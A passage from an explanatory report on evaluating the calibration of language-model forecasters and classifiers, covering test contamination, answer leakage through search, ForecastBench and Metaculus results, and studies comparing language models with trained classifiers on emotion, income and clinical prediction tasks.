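Moving to later questions from the same market seems to have done less harm. Laplace AI Research's *Tarot-Draw 4B* reports that a larger version of the model had an ECE of 0.017 on the 3,000 Manifold questions and 0.053 on 277 later ones. The increase could be due to the smaller sample, since a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance with ten bins and 277 questions. The base rate also rose, from 40% to 49%. The average forecast can't differ from the base rate by more than the ECE, so it must have risen too, from at most 42% to at least 44%. The later questions therefore differed in ways the model could partly detect, so this was more than a simple label shift.

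### Questions the model may have seen

The developers of a spam filter know which emails they trained it on. Companies rarely publish the training data of their language models, so outsiders can't be sure that a test is free of contamination, which is the presence of test questions and their answers in the training data.

Contamination can make a model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in every answer. It has memorised half of the test questions and gets them all right, but it gets only 80% of the others right. Its accuracy on the test is 90%, which is 5 percentage points below its stated confidence. On new questions, the gap is 15 points.

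The cleanest remedy is to ask about events that happened after training ended. But Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a developer's stated training cutoff is only a guide. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it did not know about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a possible visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date as the limit, because developers rarely change a model's weights after release. The tests of the Tarot-Draw models on Manifold followed this rule.

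Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on Polymarket questions without search tools. On about 1,500 questions settled after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, against 0.216 for the base rate. Qwen2.5 scored 0.210 with 32 billion parameters and 0.234 with 7 billion. Li and colleagues describe these questions as later than the models' training data, but three of the Claude models have stated cutoffs after June 2025. The fourth, Opus 4.1, had the best score, so memorised outcomes probably don't explain the small advantage over the base rate. For Claude Opus, they report a reliability of 0.012, which corresponds to a typical gap of 11 percentage points between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies.

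The choice of old questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. The researcher needs a known answer to score the model, and she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a model given the date of the test can infer that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had been settled early in this way, and at least 10% in another. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

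### Search tools that leak the answer

Many forecasting systems search the web. To test them on past questions, researchers usually restrict the search to pages dated before a question was asked. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 393 settled questions and nearly 39,000 pages from Google. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one directly revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were higher, at 81% and 55%. A language model judged the pages, and it agreed exactly with human annotators on 76% of a sample.

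One question from 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a page first published in 2017 whose owners kept adding launches until 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing recent, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

El Lahib and colleagues then had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions for which the search had found the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only the clean pages, about the same as without any pages (0.244), but 0.108 with only the pages that contained important later information or revealed the answer. Someone who saw only the last score would have thought the model was very good at forecasting. Filtering out pages with later dates doesn't fully solve the problem, because some pages have wrong dates.

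A safer approach is to store pages at the time and search only that archive. *Hindcast* (2026) replays prediction markets this way, with an archive that ends on 31 January 2026 and a forecasting date one day before each market closes. Forecasting a day ahead is often much easier than forecasting months ahead, so scores from such a test don't apply to longer forecasts.

Even a properly conducted search can return other people's forecasts. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) found that every model it tested, from an untrained one with 35 billion parameters to Claude Opus 4.5, moved its forecasts close to the market price when it could see that price, and that none reliably beat the market. The paper therefore hides the price from the models in its main tests.

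### ForecastBench

The surest way to avoid all these leaks is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this with regular rounds of 500 questions. Half come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and software generates the other half from data series such as share prices and conflict statistics. ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

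In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, by the company Cassi AI, combines several language models with a search for recent news. The p-value for the difference from superforecasters was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. As with calibration tests, a high p-value doesn't prove that there is no difference.

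The leaderboard now uses the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier). Always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. Because forecasters answer different questions, the Brier score is adjusted for difficulty. For questions from forecasting platforms, the adjusted score is the forecaster's average Brier score minus the market price's average score on the same questions, plus the market price's average score on all questions.

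In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of these market questions, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the price that ForecastBench supplies with each question. These are the results as of 11 August 2026, with the indices converted back to adjusted Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Adjusted Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |
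| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Market price when forecasts were due | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Market price supplied, ten days older | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The same models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |

ForecastBench's simple models did hardly better than a constant forecast of 50% when they weren't given the market price. They did much better when given the price, but copying it would have scored better still. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price at the due date, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. In separate tests, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had seen the prices, did beat the market. Dominus argues that these two tests need no such correction because others had singled out both before the analysis.

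Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same limitation and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The human result on market questions comes from only 57 settled questions, on which superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100.

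The index can also change even if the forecasts stay the same. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the questions added to the pool were harder for the market. Raw Brier scores from different benchmarks are even harder to compare. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports 0.227 for Claude Opus 4.5 on 300 Kalshi questions and compares this with the 0.15 to 0.20 that superforecasters typically get on similar questions. But a forecaster who knows only the base rate expects a score of 0.25 on events with a 50% chance and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance, so a small difference in the questions could explain the gap. On ForecastBench, half of the market questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%, which keeps the scores low.

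None of these rankings measures calibration separately, so anyone who wants to use a system's probabilities directly still needs a reliability diagram or a similar check.

### Metaculus and other kinds of questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a live test that avoids two of these problems. Its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems at about the same time, and the AI systems can't see their answers. Since 2024, teams of the ten best AI systems have competed with ten professionals. A score of zero means that the two groups performed equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a score of −0.26 for the latest round. In that round's individual rankings, professionals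 took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August in a separate Metaculus contest open to the public. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI systems at least as good as the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but says that we still need to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds. One example is a conditional question, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Moving to new kinds of questions is another case of distribution shift. A company's questions about its own suppliers or customers also differ from those on any leaderboard, and often there is no market price to start from.

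### Few questions and shared causes

Live tests produce few resolved questions, so chance can affect rankings. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster with moderately noisy probabilities beats a perfect forecaster in 24% of 50-question tournaments. In the spring round at Metaculus, with 99 shared questions, the 95% interval for the AI team's score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. If scores vary as much in future rounds, distinguishing a difference of 0.26 from chance would take about 19,000 questions.

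A test set gives even less information when its outcomes share a cause. Suppose it has 100 questions about events that all depend on an election, which either party has a 50% chance of winning. Each event has a 90% chance of happening if the first party wins and a 10% chance if the second does, so the right forecast for every event is 50%. After the election, about 90 or about 10 of the events happen, and these forecasts appear to be wrong by about 40 percentage points. By the formula for grouped cases in the previous section, the 100 questions give about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

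A gambler who gives every event 90% gets an average Brier score of 0.09 if the first party wins and 0.73 if the second does. The honest forecaster gets 0.25 either way, which is better than the gambler's average of 0.41 across the two outcomes, but the gambler still scores better half the time. On a leaderboard with many entries, some will probably have made the right bet, whether or not their developers intended to, so the top entry's score is probably partly luck.

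Comparing several models doesn't solve this, because they often make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.75 between the squared errors of the Claude models on the later questions. More questions from the same few months don't help much either if they depend on the same election or war. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with a new forecasting date, so that a major event is still unknown in only one of them.

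## Direct comparisons of classifiers and language models

Forecasting leaderboards compare language models with people and market prices, but someone who already has a trained classifier needs to know how it compares with a language model on the same cases. Few studies make this comparison and report calibration for both. In medicine, for example, *CURA* (2026) notes that most studies of language models for risk prediction focus on discrimination and give little attention to calibration.

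### What a fair comparison holds equal

In a direct comparison, both systems have to predict the same event on the same cases. A classifier learns from examples how the labellers used a word, while a language model has only the wording of the question. GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments, groups many positive feelings under "joy". Piccolo and colleagues found that the decision model Jev assigned 306 of the 2,034 test comments labelled "joy" to anger, while a classifier trained on that dataset assigned 126. Part of this difference may come from the dataset's unusual definition of joy, which Jev had no way to learn.

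*Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* tested how well language models calculate EuroSCORE II, a logistic regression formula for the risk of dying after heart surgery. Most of the models gave figures higher than the formula's correct value. The study did not compare the figures with actual deaths, so it measures how well the models read records and do arithmetic, not whether their probabilities or the formula's are calibrated.

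Both systems should also have equal access to labels, or the comparison should at least state the difference. If only the classifier was trained on a hospital's own records and it performs better there, the labels may be the whole reason. An informative comparison either gives both systems the same labelled cases or tests how well each would serve a user who has no labels. Such a user would need a classifier already trained on other data.

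Anyone who has labels to train a classifier can also use some of them to recalibrate it, so comparing only raw outputs can penalise miscalibration that is quick to fix. Comparisons should report results for both systems before and after recalibration, with a proper score alongside ECE.

Intervals for the difference between two systems should come from a paired bootstrap. They are narrower when the systems make more of the same mistakes. OpenAI's Decisions API and GPT-6 Luna, the model behind it, agree on most texts, and Piccolo and colleagues' 90% interval for the difference in their accuracy scores was 0.012 wide. The leading systems used without labels and the classifiers trained on the target dataset err on different texts, and the intervals for the differences between them were 0.045 to 0.058 wide. Pairing also helps with ECE, because much of the upward bias from resampling cancels in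 the difference.

A language model also needs to be tested with several prompts, because its measured performance can depend heavily on the prompt. On one small dataset, Qwen3.5-2B was given four versions of the same question, which varied the wording and the order of the options. Its accuracy score differed by 31 points out of 100 between the best and worst versions.

### Emotions in short texts

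In November 2026, Piccolo and colleagues published the first comparison of several decision models with general language models and conventional classifiers. They tested the models on 12,633 texts in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian, from ten datasets of tweets, Reddit and Facebook posts, and online comments. The task was to label each text as joy, sadness, anger or fear.

The classifiers were two encoders, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, which are language models that output a class instead of generating text. The team fine-tuned each encoder on each dataset separately, three times with different random seeds, and tested every version on all the datasets. This gives one result for texts like those in the training data and another for texts from other datasets. The decision models (Jev, OpenAI's Decisions API and Strands Decider 2B) and two general Qwen models had no labelled examples.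 The Qwen models' probabilities came from label scoring, which compares the token probabilities of the possible labels.

In the table below, ECE covers only the top emotion and uses 15 bins, and the Brier score is the sum over all four emotions. The figures are averages over ten test sets, except those for XLM-EMO, which are averages over eight because its public version was trained on the other two.

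| System | ECE | ECE, recalibrated | Brier score | Brier score, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.098 | 0.047 | 0.286 | 0.270 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.280 | 0.265 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 0.088 | 0.037 | 0.301 | 0.292 |
| tabularisai, tuned on the target dataset | 0.129 | 0.047 | 0.305 | 0.272 |
| XLM-EMO, tuned on the target dataset | 0.134 | 0.052 | 0.308 | 0.267 |
| tabularisai, tuned on another dataset | 0.226 | 0.059 | 0.527 | 0.440 |
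| XLM-EMO, tuned on another dataset | 0.195 | 0.059 | 0.443 | 0.372 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, label scoring | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.403 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, label scoring | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.309 | 0.301 |

Using the probabilities as returned, the decision models had a lower ECE than the encoders, even those tuned on the target dataset, and every paired interval for these differences excluded zero. But on familiar texts, none of the differences in Brier score between decision models and encoders was significant after correction for the number of tests, because the encoders' accuracy made up for their overconfidence.

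Temperature scaling removed most of that overconfidence. The fitted temperature averaged 2.8 for the encoders, and was about 1.4 for Jev and OpenAI's system and 0.8 for Strands Decider 2B, which was slightly underconfident. After scaling, no difference in ECE between decision models and encoders on familiar texts was distinguishable from zero. Strands Decider 2B also had a significantly worse Brier score than both encoders. Its score was 0.046 worse than XLM-EMO's, although its ECE before scaling had been 0.046 better.

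The recalibrated figures are the relevant ones for a team with its own labelled texts, because it can fit a temperature on some of them. The training method may also have contributed to the raw overconfidence. Piccolo and colleagues trained for up to 20 passes through the data and kept the version with the best macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights each emotion equally and ignores confidence. Stopping when log loss on held-out texts began to rise might have given better raw probabilities.

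A user without labels cannot achieve the recalibrated ECE of 0.059 for encoders tuned on another dataset, because Piccolo and colleagues fitted that temperature on the labels of half of each test set and measured the result on the other half. They also tried a temperature from the dataset on which the encoder had trained, which this user could obtain. It averaged 2.1, apparently too low for unfamiliar texts, and left an ECE of 0.120 for tabularisai and 0.101 for XLM-EMO. The decision models had a slightly lower ECE without recalibration, and they were also much more accurate than these encoders on unfamiliar texts. Jev's macro-F1 averaged 0.708 over the ten test sets, against 0.553 for tabularisai tuned on another dataset and 0.717 for tabularisai tuned on the target dataset.

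### What happens to the simple contrast

In this comparison, the type of model was a poor guide to calibration. Qwen3.5-4B, a general language model with no training for this task or the decision format, had the lowest raw ECE, 0.074. Conventional classifiers tested on unfamiliar data had the highest. Whether a model had learned from similar texts mattered more than its type, at least among the encoders.

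Although Qwen3.5-4B had the lowest ECE, its probabilities were worse by Brier score than those from Jev or OpenAI's system, and its macro-F1 was about 4 points lower than Jev's.

Two pairs of related systems help separate the effect of training from the effect of output format. One pair is Strands Decider 2B and Qwen3.5-2B, which share a base model. With label scoring, Qwen3.5-2B also gives a probability for every option, but Strands Decider 2B had a lower ECE and a much lower Brier score both before and after recalibration. The training of Strands Decider 2B therefore seems to explain its better probabilities as well as its higher accuracy.

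The other pair, OpenAI's Decisions API and GPT-6 Luna, had macro-F1 scores of 0.707 and 0.706, and the paired interval was narrow enough to rule out a difference of even one point. With one request at a time, the ordinary API took 5.4 times as long. It gave no probabilities for the alternatives, so we can't tell whether the decision endpoint improved the model's calibration or just made its probabilities visible.

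### How far these results reach

Some of the test sets are small enough to inflate ECE considerably. On the smallest, which has 163 texts, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.09 by chance if its predictions were spread evenly over ten bins, with probabilities near 0.7. The average over all ten test sets, weighted equally as in the table, would be about 0.05. Real predictions cluster closer to 1, where chance gaps between confidence and accuracy are smaller, so the ECE due to chance is probably lower. Still, much of the 0.037 to 0.059 that remains after recalibration could be noise, so the ranking of systems within that range deserves little weight.

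The task is also narrow, since all the texts come from social media and there are only four answers. Piccolo and colleagues removed 5,237 texts that annotators had marked with more than one of the four emotions, which probably excluded many of the most ambiguous cases. A decision model that does well on this task could be badly calibrated on a bank's fraud question, where one answer is extremely rare. The closed systems may also have been trained on these public datasets, which could make their probabilities look better than they would on new texts.

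No system in the study wrote out a probability, so the study gives no evidence about verbalized probabilities. The team added the calibration analysis late. They finalized the list of comparisons after seeing the average scores but before computing any interval.

### Predicting income from census answers

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested whether language models could express the uncertainty in predicting people's outcomes. People with identical records can have different outcomes, so even the best possible model would often have to give a probability such as 40% or 60%. Judging whether a comment is angry usually involves less uncertainty, because most readers can tell from the text.

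Cruz and colleagues' main task was to predict from ten facts, such as age and occupation, whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year. They turned each row of census data into a short text and tested the models on 160,000 people from 2018. The language models saw no labelled examples. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression and XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, on 1.5 million other rows.

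They read the language models' probabilities both from the tokens A and B in a multiple-choice question and from a number between 0 and 1 that the models wrote. The instruction-tuned versions below had gone through post-training, unlike the base versions.

| Model | ECE, choice | Brier score, choice | ECE, written | Brier score, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
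| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | 0.18 | – | – |
| XGBoost | 0.00 | 0.13 | – | – |

About 37% of the people earned more than $50,000, so forecasting 37% for everyone, with no information about the individual, would have given a Brier score of 0.233. On the multiple-choice question, GPT-4o mini and the instruction-tuned Llama scored worse than that, although they could rank people by likely income (their AUROC was 0.85 or higher).

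Base models were underconfident, and instruction-tuned models were overconfident. The base models' scores clustered around 0.5, while the instruction-tuned models' scores were often close to 0 or 1. Llama 3 70B's average confidence was 7 percentage points below its accuracy in the base version and 22 points above it in the instruction-tuned version, although both versions had an AUROC of 0.86. In another test, Cruz and colleagues first gave Mixtral 8x7B only a person's birthplace and race, which are weak predictors of income, and then added facts two at a time. The instruction-tuned version's scores were far more spread out than the base version's at every step.

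The base models' underconfidence seems to conflict with the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues later found in base models on short factual questions. One possible reason is that little of the pretraining text resembles census records turned into lists. Another is that Cruz and colleagues averaged each score over both orders of the two options. If a model gives the first option 90% regardless of its content, each option averages exactly 50%, so a preference for one position would look like underconfidence.

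Most instruction-tuned models had lower ECE when they wrote their probabilities as numbers. GPT-4o mini's ECE was 0.05, close to logistic regression's 0.03, and its Brier score was better (0.16 against 0.18) because it discriminated better. The two measures therefore rank these two models differently. XGBoost beat both models on every measure, but it was trained on 1.5 million labelled rows, so its lead shows the value of labels more than a weakness specific to language models.

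The averages also hid errors in subgroups. The instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores 17 percentage points lower on average than it gave Asian people with the same true chance of a high income.

### Many tables instead of one

A single census task can't show whether these errors are typical. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) used the same software on 31 tables about subjects such as finance, medicine and transport. The models also predicted other columns in those tables, for 316 tasks in all.

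The models again received no labelled examples, and their probabilities came from the answer tokens. The median AUROC was 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.71 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but AUROC was above 0.9 on some tasks and no better than chance on others. The median ECEs were 0.24 and 0.17, respectively. With about 1,000 rows per task, random variation accounts for only a small part of these calibration errors.

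The error took a different form than in the census study. On many tasks, the whole calibration curve lay above or below the diagonal, so the model's scores were either all too low or all too high. ECE is then the difference between the average score and the base rate. If a model's scores are all too high and average 35% for an event that happens 15% of the time, its ECE is 0.20, even if it ranks the cases well.

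A user who knows the base rate can therefore spot this error without labelling any cases. Adding one constant to every logit would correct much of it, which fits Estienne and colleagues' finding that label-scored models need a shift for each class.

Ren and colleagues also found that a model's success on one question was a poor predictor of its success on another. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's AUROC was between datasets, and the rest was between columns of the same table. Some columns are harder for any model to predict, and when the team divided each AUROC by that of a trained XGBoost model to account for this, the share between datasets rose to 53%. The variation between columns is another reason for users of decision models to test each question separately. The study compared XGBoost with the language models only on AUROC, so it doesn't show how much better calibrated a trained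 classifier would have been.

### Predicting what happens to patients

The most direct comparisons with conventional risk models are in medicine. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with boosted trees on records from two American medical centres. The models predicted whether a patient would go home within 24 hours and whether an emergency patient would move to intensive care within 24 hours. The trees were trained on the hospitals' records. The GPT models gave a prediction and a probability for 1,500 patients at each centre. Their prompts contained either no examples or five labelled patients, similar ones where possible.

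| Model | Discharge, AUROC | Discharge, Brier score | Intensive care, AUROC | Intensive care, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with five examples | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| Boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |

The trees' calibration curves nearly followed the diagonal, while the curves for both GPT models were far from it. On the discharge task, GPT-4's Brier score was about 0.25, which is what a constant forecast of 50% always gets.

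Brown and colleagues interpret the Brier score as a measure of calibration, and the intensive care results show why that is risky. GPT-3.5 had a Brier score of 0.060 with an AUROC barely above chance. This was possible only because few patients went to intensive care, probably 6% or fewer, so a model could score well by giving nearly everyone a low probability. GPT-4 discriminated slightly better, but its Brier score was more than three times as high.

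The published intervals are also too narrow. GPT-4's AUROC on the discharge task has a 95% interval of 0.625 to 0.634, but a sample of 1,500 patients can't estimate it more precisely than about ±0.03. The interval seems to describe the average of the study's 30 bootstrap samples, so more resampling would narrow it even with no new patients. The conclusion still holds because the gap between GPT-4 and the trees is so large. However, it applies to two old language models that were not recalibrated and had at most five labels, while the trees had thousands.

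In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026), who both work for the Paris company TinyPred, gave language models and conventional models more equal access to labels. The models predicted death from sepsis, the spread of gastric cancer to the lymph nodes, and the type of acute leukaemia. Bigan and Dufour gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B the records and outcomes of 10, 20 or 50 patients in the prompt, and trained five conventional models, including logistic regression and boosted trees, on the same patients. They repeated each comparison with nine different sets of training patients and tested on 400 others.

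With 10 training patients, both language models had a significantly higher AUROC than every conventional model on all three tasks. With 20, this held for sepsis and gastric cancer. The advantage came from the language models' medical knowledge. When Bigan and Dufour replaced names such as "creatinine" with codes and standardised the values, the language models did no better than the conventional ones.

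However, their raw probabilities were very poor because nearly all were close to 0 or 1. After recalibration on the same few training patients, their Brier scores were comparable to those of the best conventional models. Beta calibration worked best overall. Platt scaling squeezed all the probabilities into a narrow range, and on two of the tasks it made them less useful for treatment decisions. Calibration also varied a lot between sets of training patients, as expected with such small sets.

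This comparison also favours the language models because only they were recalibrated. Bigan and Dufour acknowledge that recalibration might have improved the conventional models too. They had also set the logistic regression, random forest and boosted trees to treat both outcomes as equally common. This setting can help find rare cases, but because only about 16% of the sepsis patients died, it raises the predicted odds of death to roughly five times their proper value. The base-rate formula from the previous section would largely correct this error.

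With enough labels, training can also improve the calibration of a language model's probabilities. *TRIAGE* (2026) fine-tuned a language model to predict outcomes from hospital measurements taken at irregular intervals, and then applied reinforcement learning. Average ECE over five benchmarks was 0.180 after fine-tuning and 0.038 after reinforcement learning, and the Brier score fell from 0.138 to 0.077. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, without this training, had an ECE of 0.239. The trained model also discriminated slightly better than the best specialised networks. These results show that reinforcement learning does not always cause the overconfidence that Yaldiz and colleagues observed.

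General language models had not reached this level without such training. *REACT-LLM* (2025) compared 15 of them with six conventional models on seven clinical outcomes and found that the language models did not yet outperform the conventional ones.

### Where the designs explain the results

The five main comparisons differ in almost everything that a fair comparison should hold equal.

| Task | Labels for the classifier | Labels for the language model | Source of its probabilities | Recalibrated |
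|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 1,305 to 24,802 texts per dataset | None | Decision models, label scoring | Both |
| Income | 1.5 million people | None | Answer tokens, written numbers | Neither |
| 31 tables | Part of each table | None | Answer tokens | Neither |
| Discharge and intensive care | Thousands of patients | None or five | Written numbers | Neither |
| Sepsis, cancer and leukaemia | 10 to 50 patients | The same patients | Answer tokens | Language models only |

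Two results recur across these comparisons. Language models given no labelled cases usually ranked cases better than the calibration of their raw probabilities would suggest, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly even at ranking hospital patients. Recalibrating on labelled cases from the target population generally improved calibration for both classifiers and language models.

The two clinical studies reached opposite results because they differed in the number of labels: conventional models did better than language models with thousands of labelled patients and worse with ten. The kind of information may also have mattered. For discharge, Brown and colleagues' trees relied heavily on audit logs, which record what staff did in the hospital's computer system, and a language model's training text probably contains little about what those entries imply. But the kind of information can't be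 the whole explanation, because GPT-4 did just as badly on intensive care, where the inputs were ordinary, such as age and vital signs.

Among the trained classifiers, XGBoost was almost perfectly calibrated on income, while the emotion encoders had an ECE of about 0.13 on familiar texts. The encoders are large networks trained on far fewer examples, which makes overconfidence much more likely.

Language models had a raw ECE of 0.07 to 0.10 on emotions and mostly 0.15 to 0.30 on income and the other tabular tasks. The gap may be due to the tasks, since an emotion is usually clear from the text and confident answers are often right, while a stranger's income is too uncertain to justify the same confidence. It may also be due to the models, which were about two years newer in the emotion study than in the income study. Nobody has run the 2026 models on the older tasks, so these two effects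 can't yet be separated.

Differences in the base rate could explain why Cruz and colleagues saw mainly overconfidence, while Ren and colleagues saw scores that were all too high or all too low. In the income task, 37% of cases were positive. This is fairly close to an even split, so failing to account for the base rate adds little error. Many of the 31 tables probably had rarer or more common outcomes, where the same failure shifts every score in one direction.

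None of the five studies gave a classifier and a language model the same labelled cases and then recalibrated both. Bigan and Dufour came closest, and recalibrating their conventional models on the same 10 to 50 patients would complete the comparison with little extra work.
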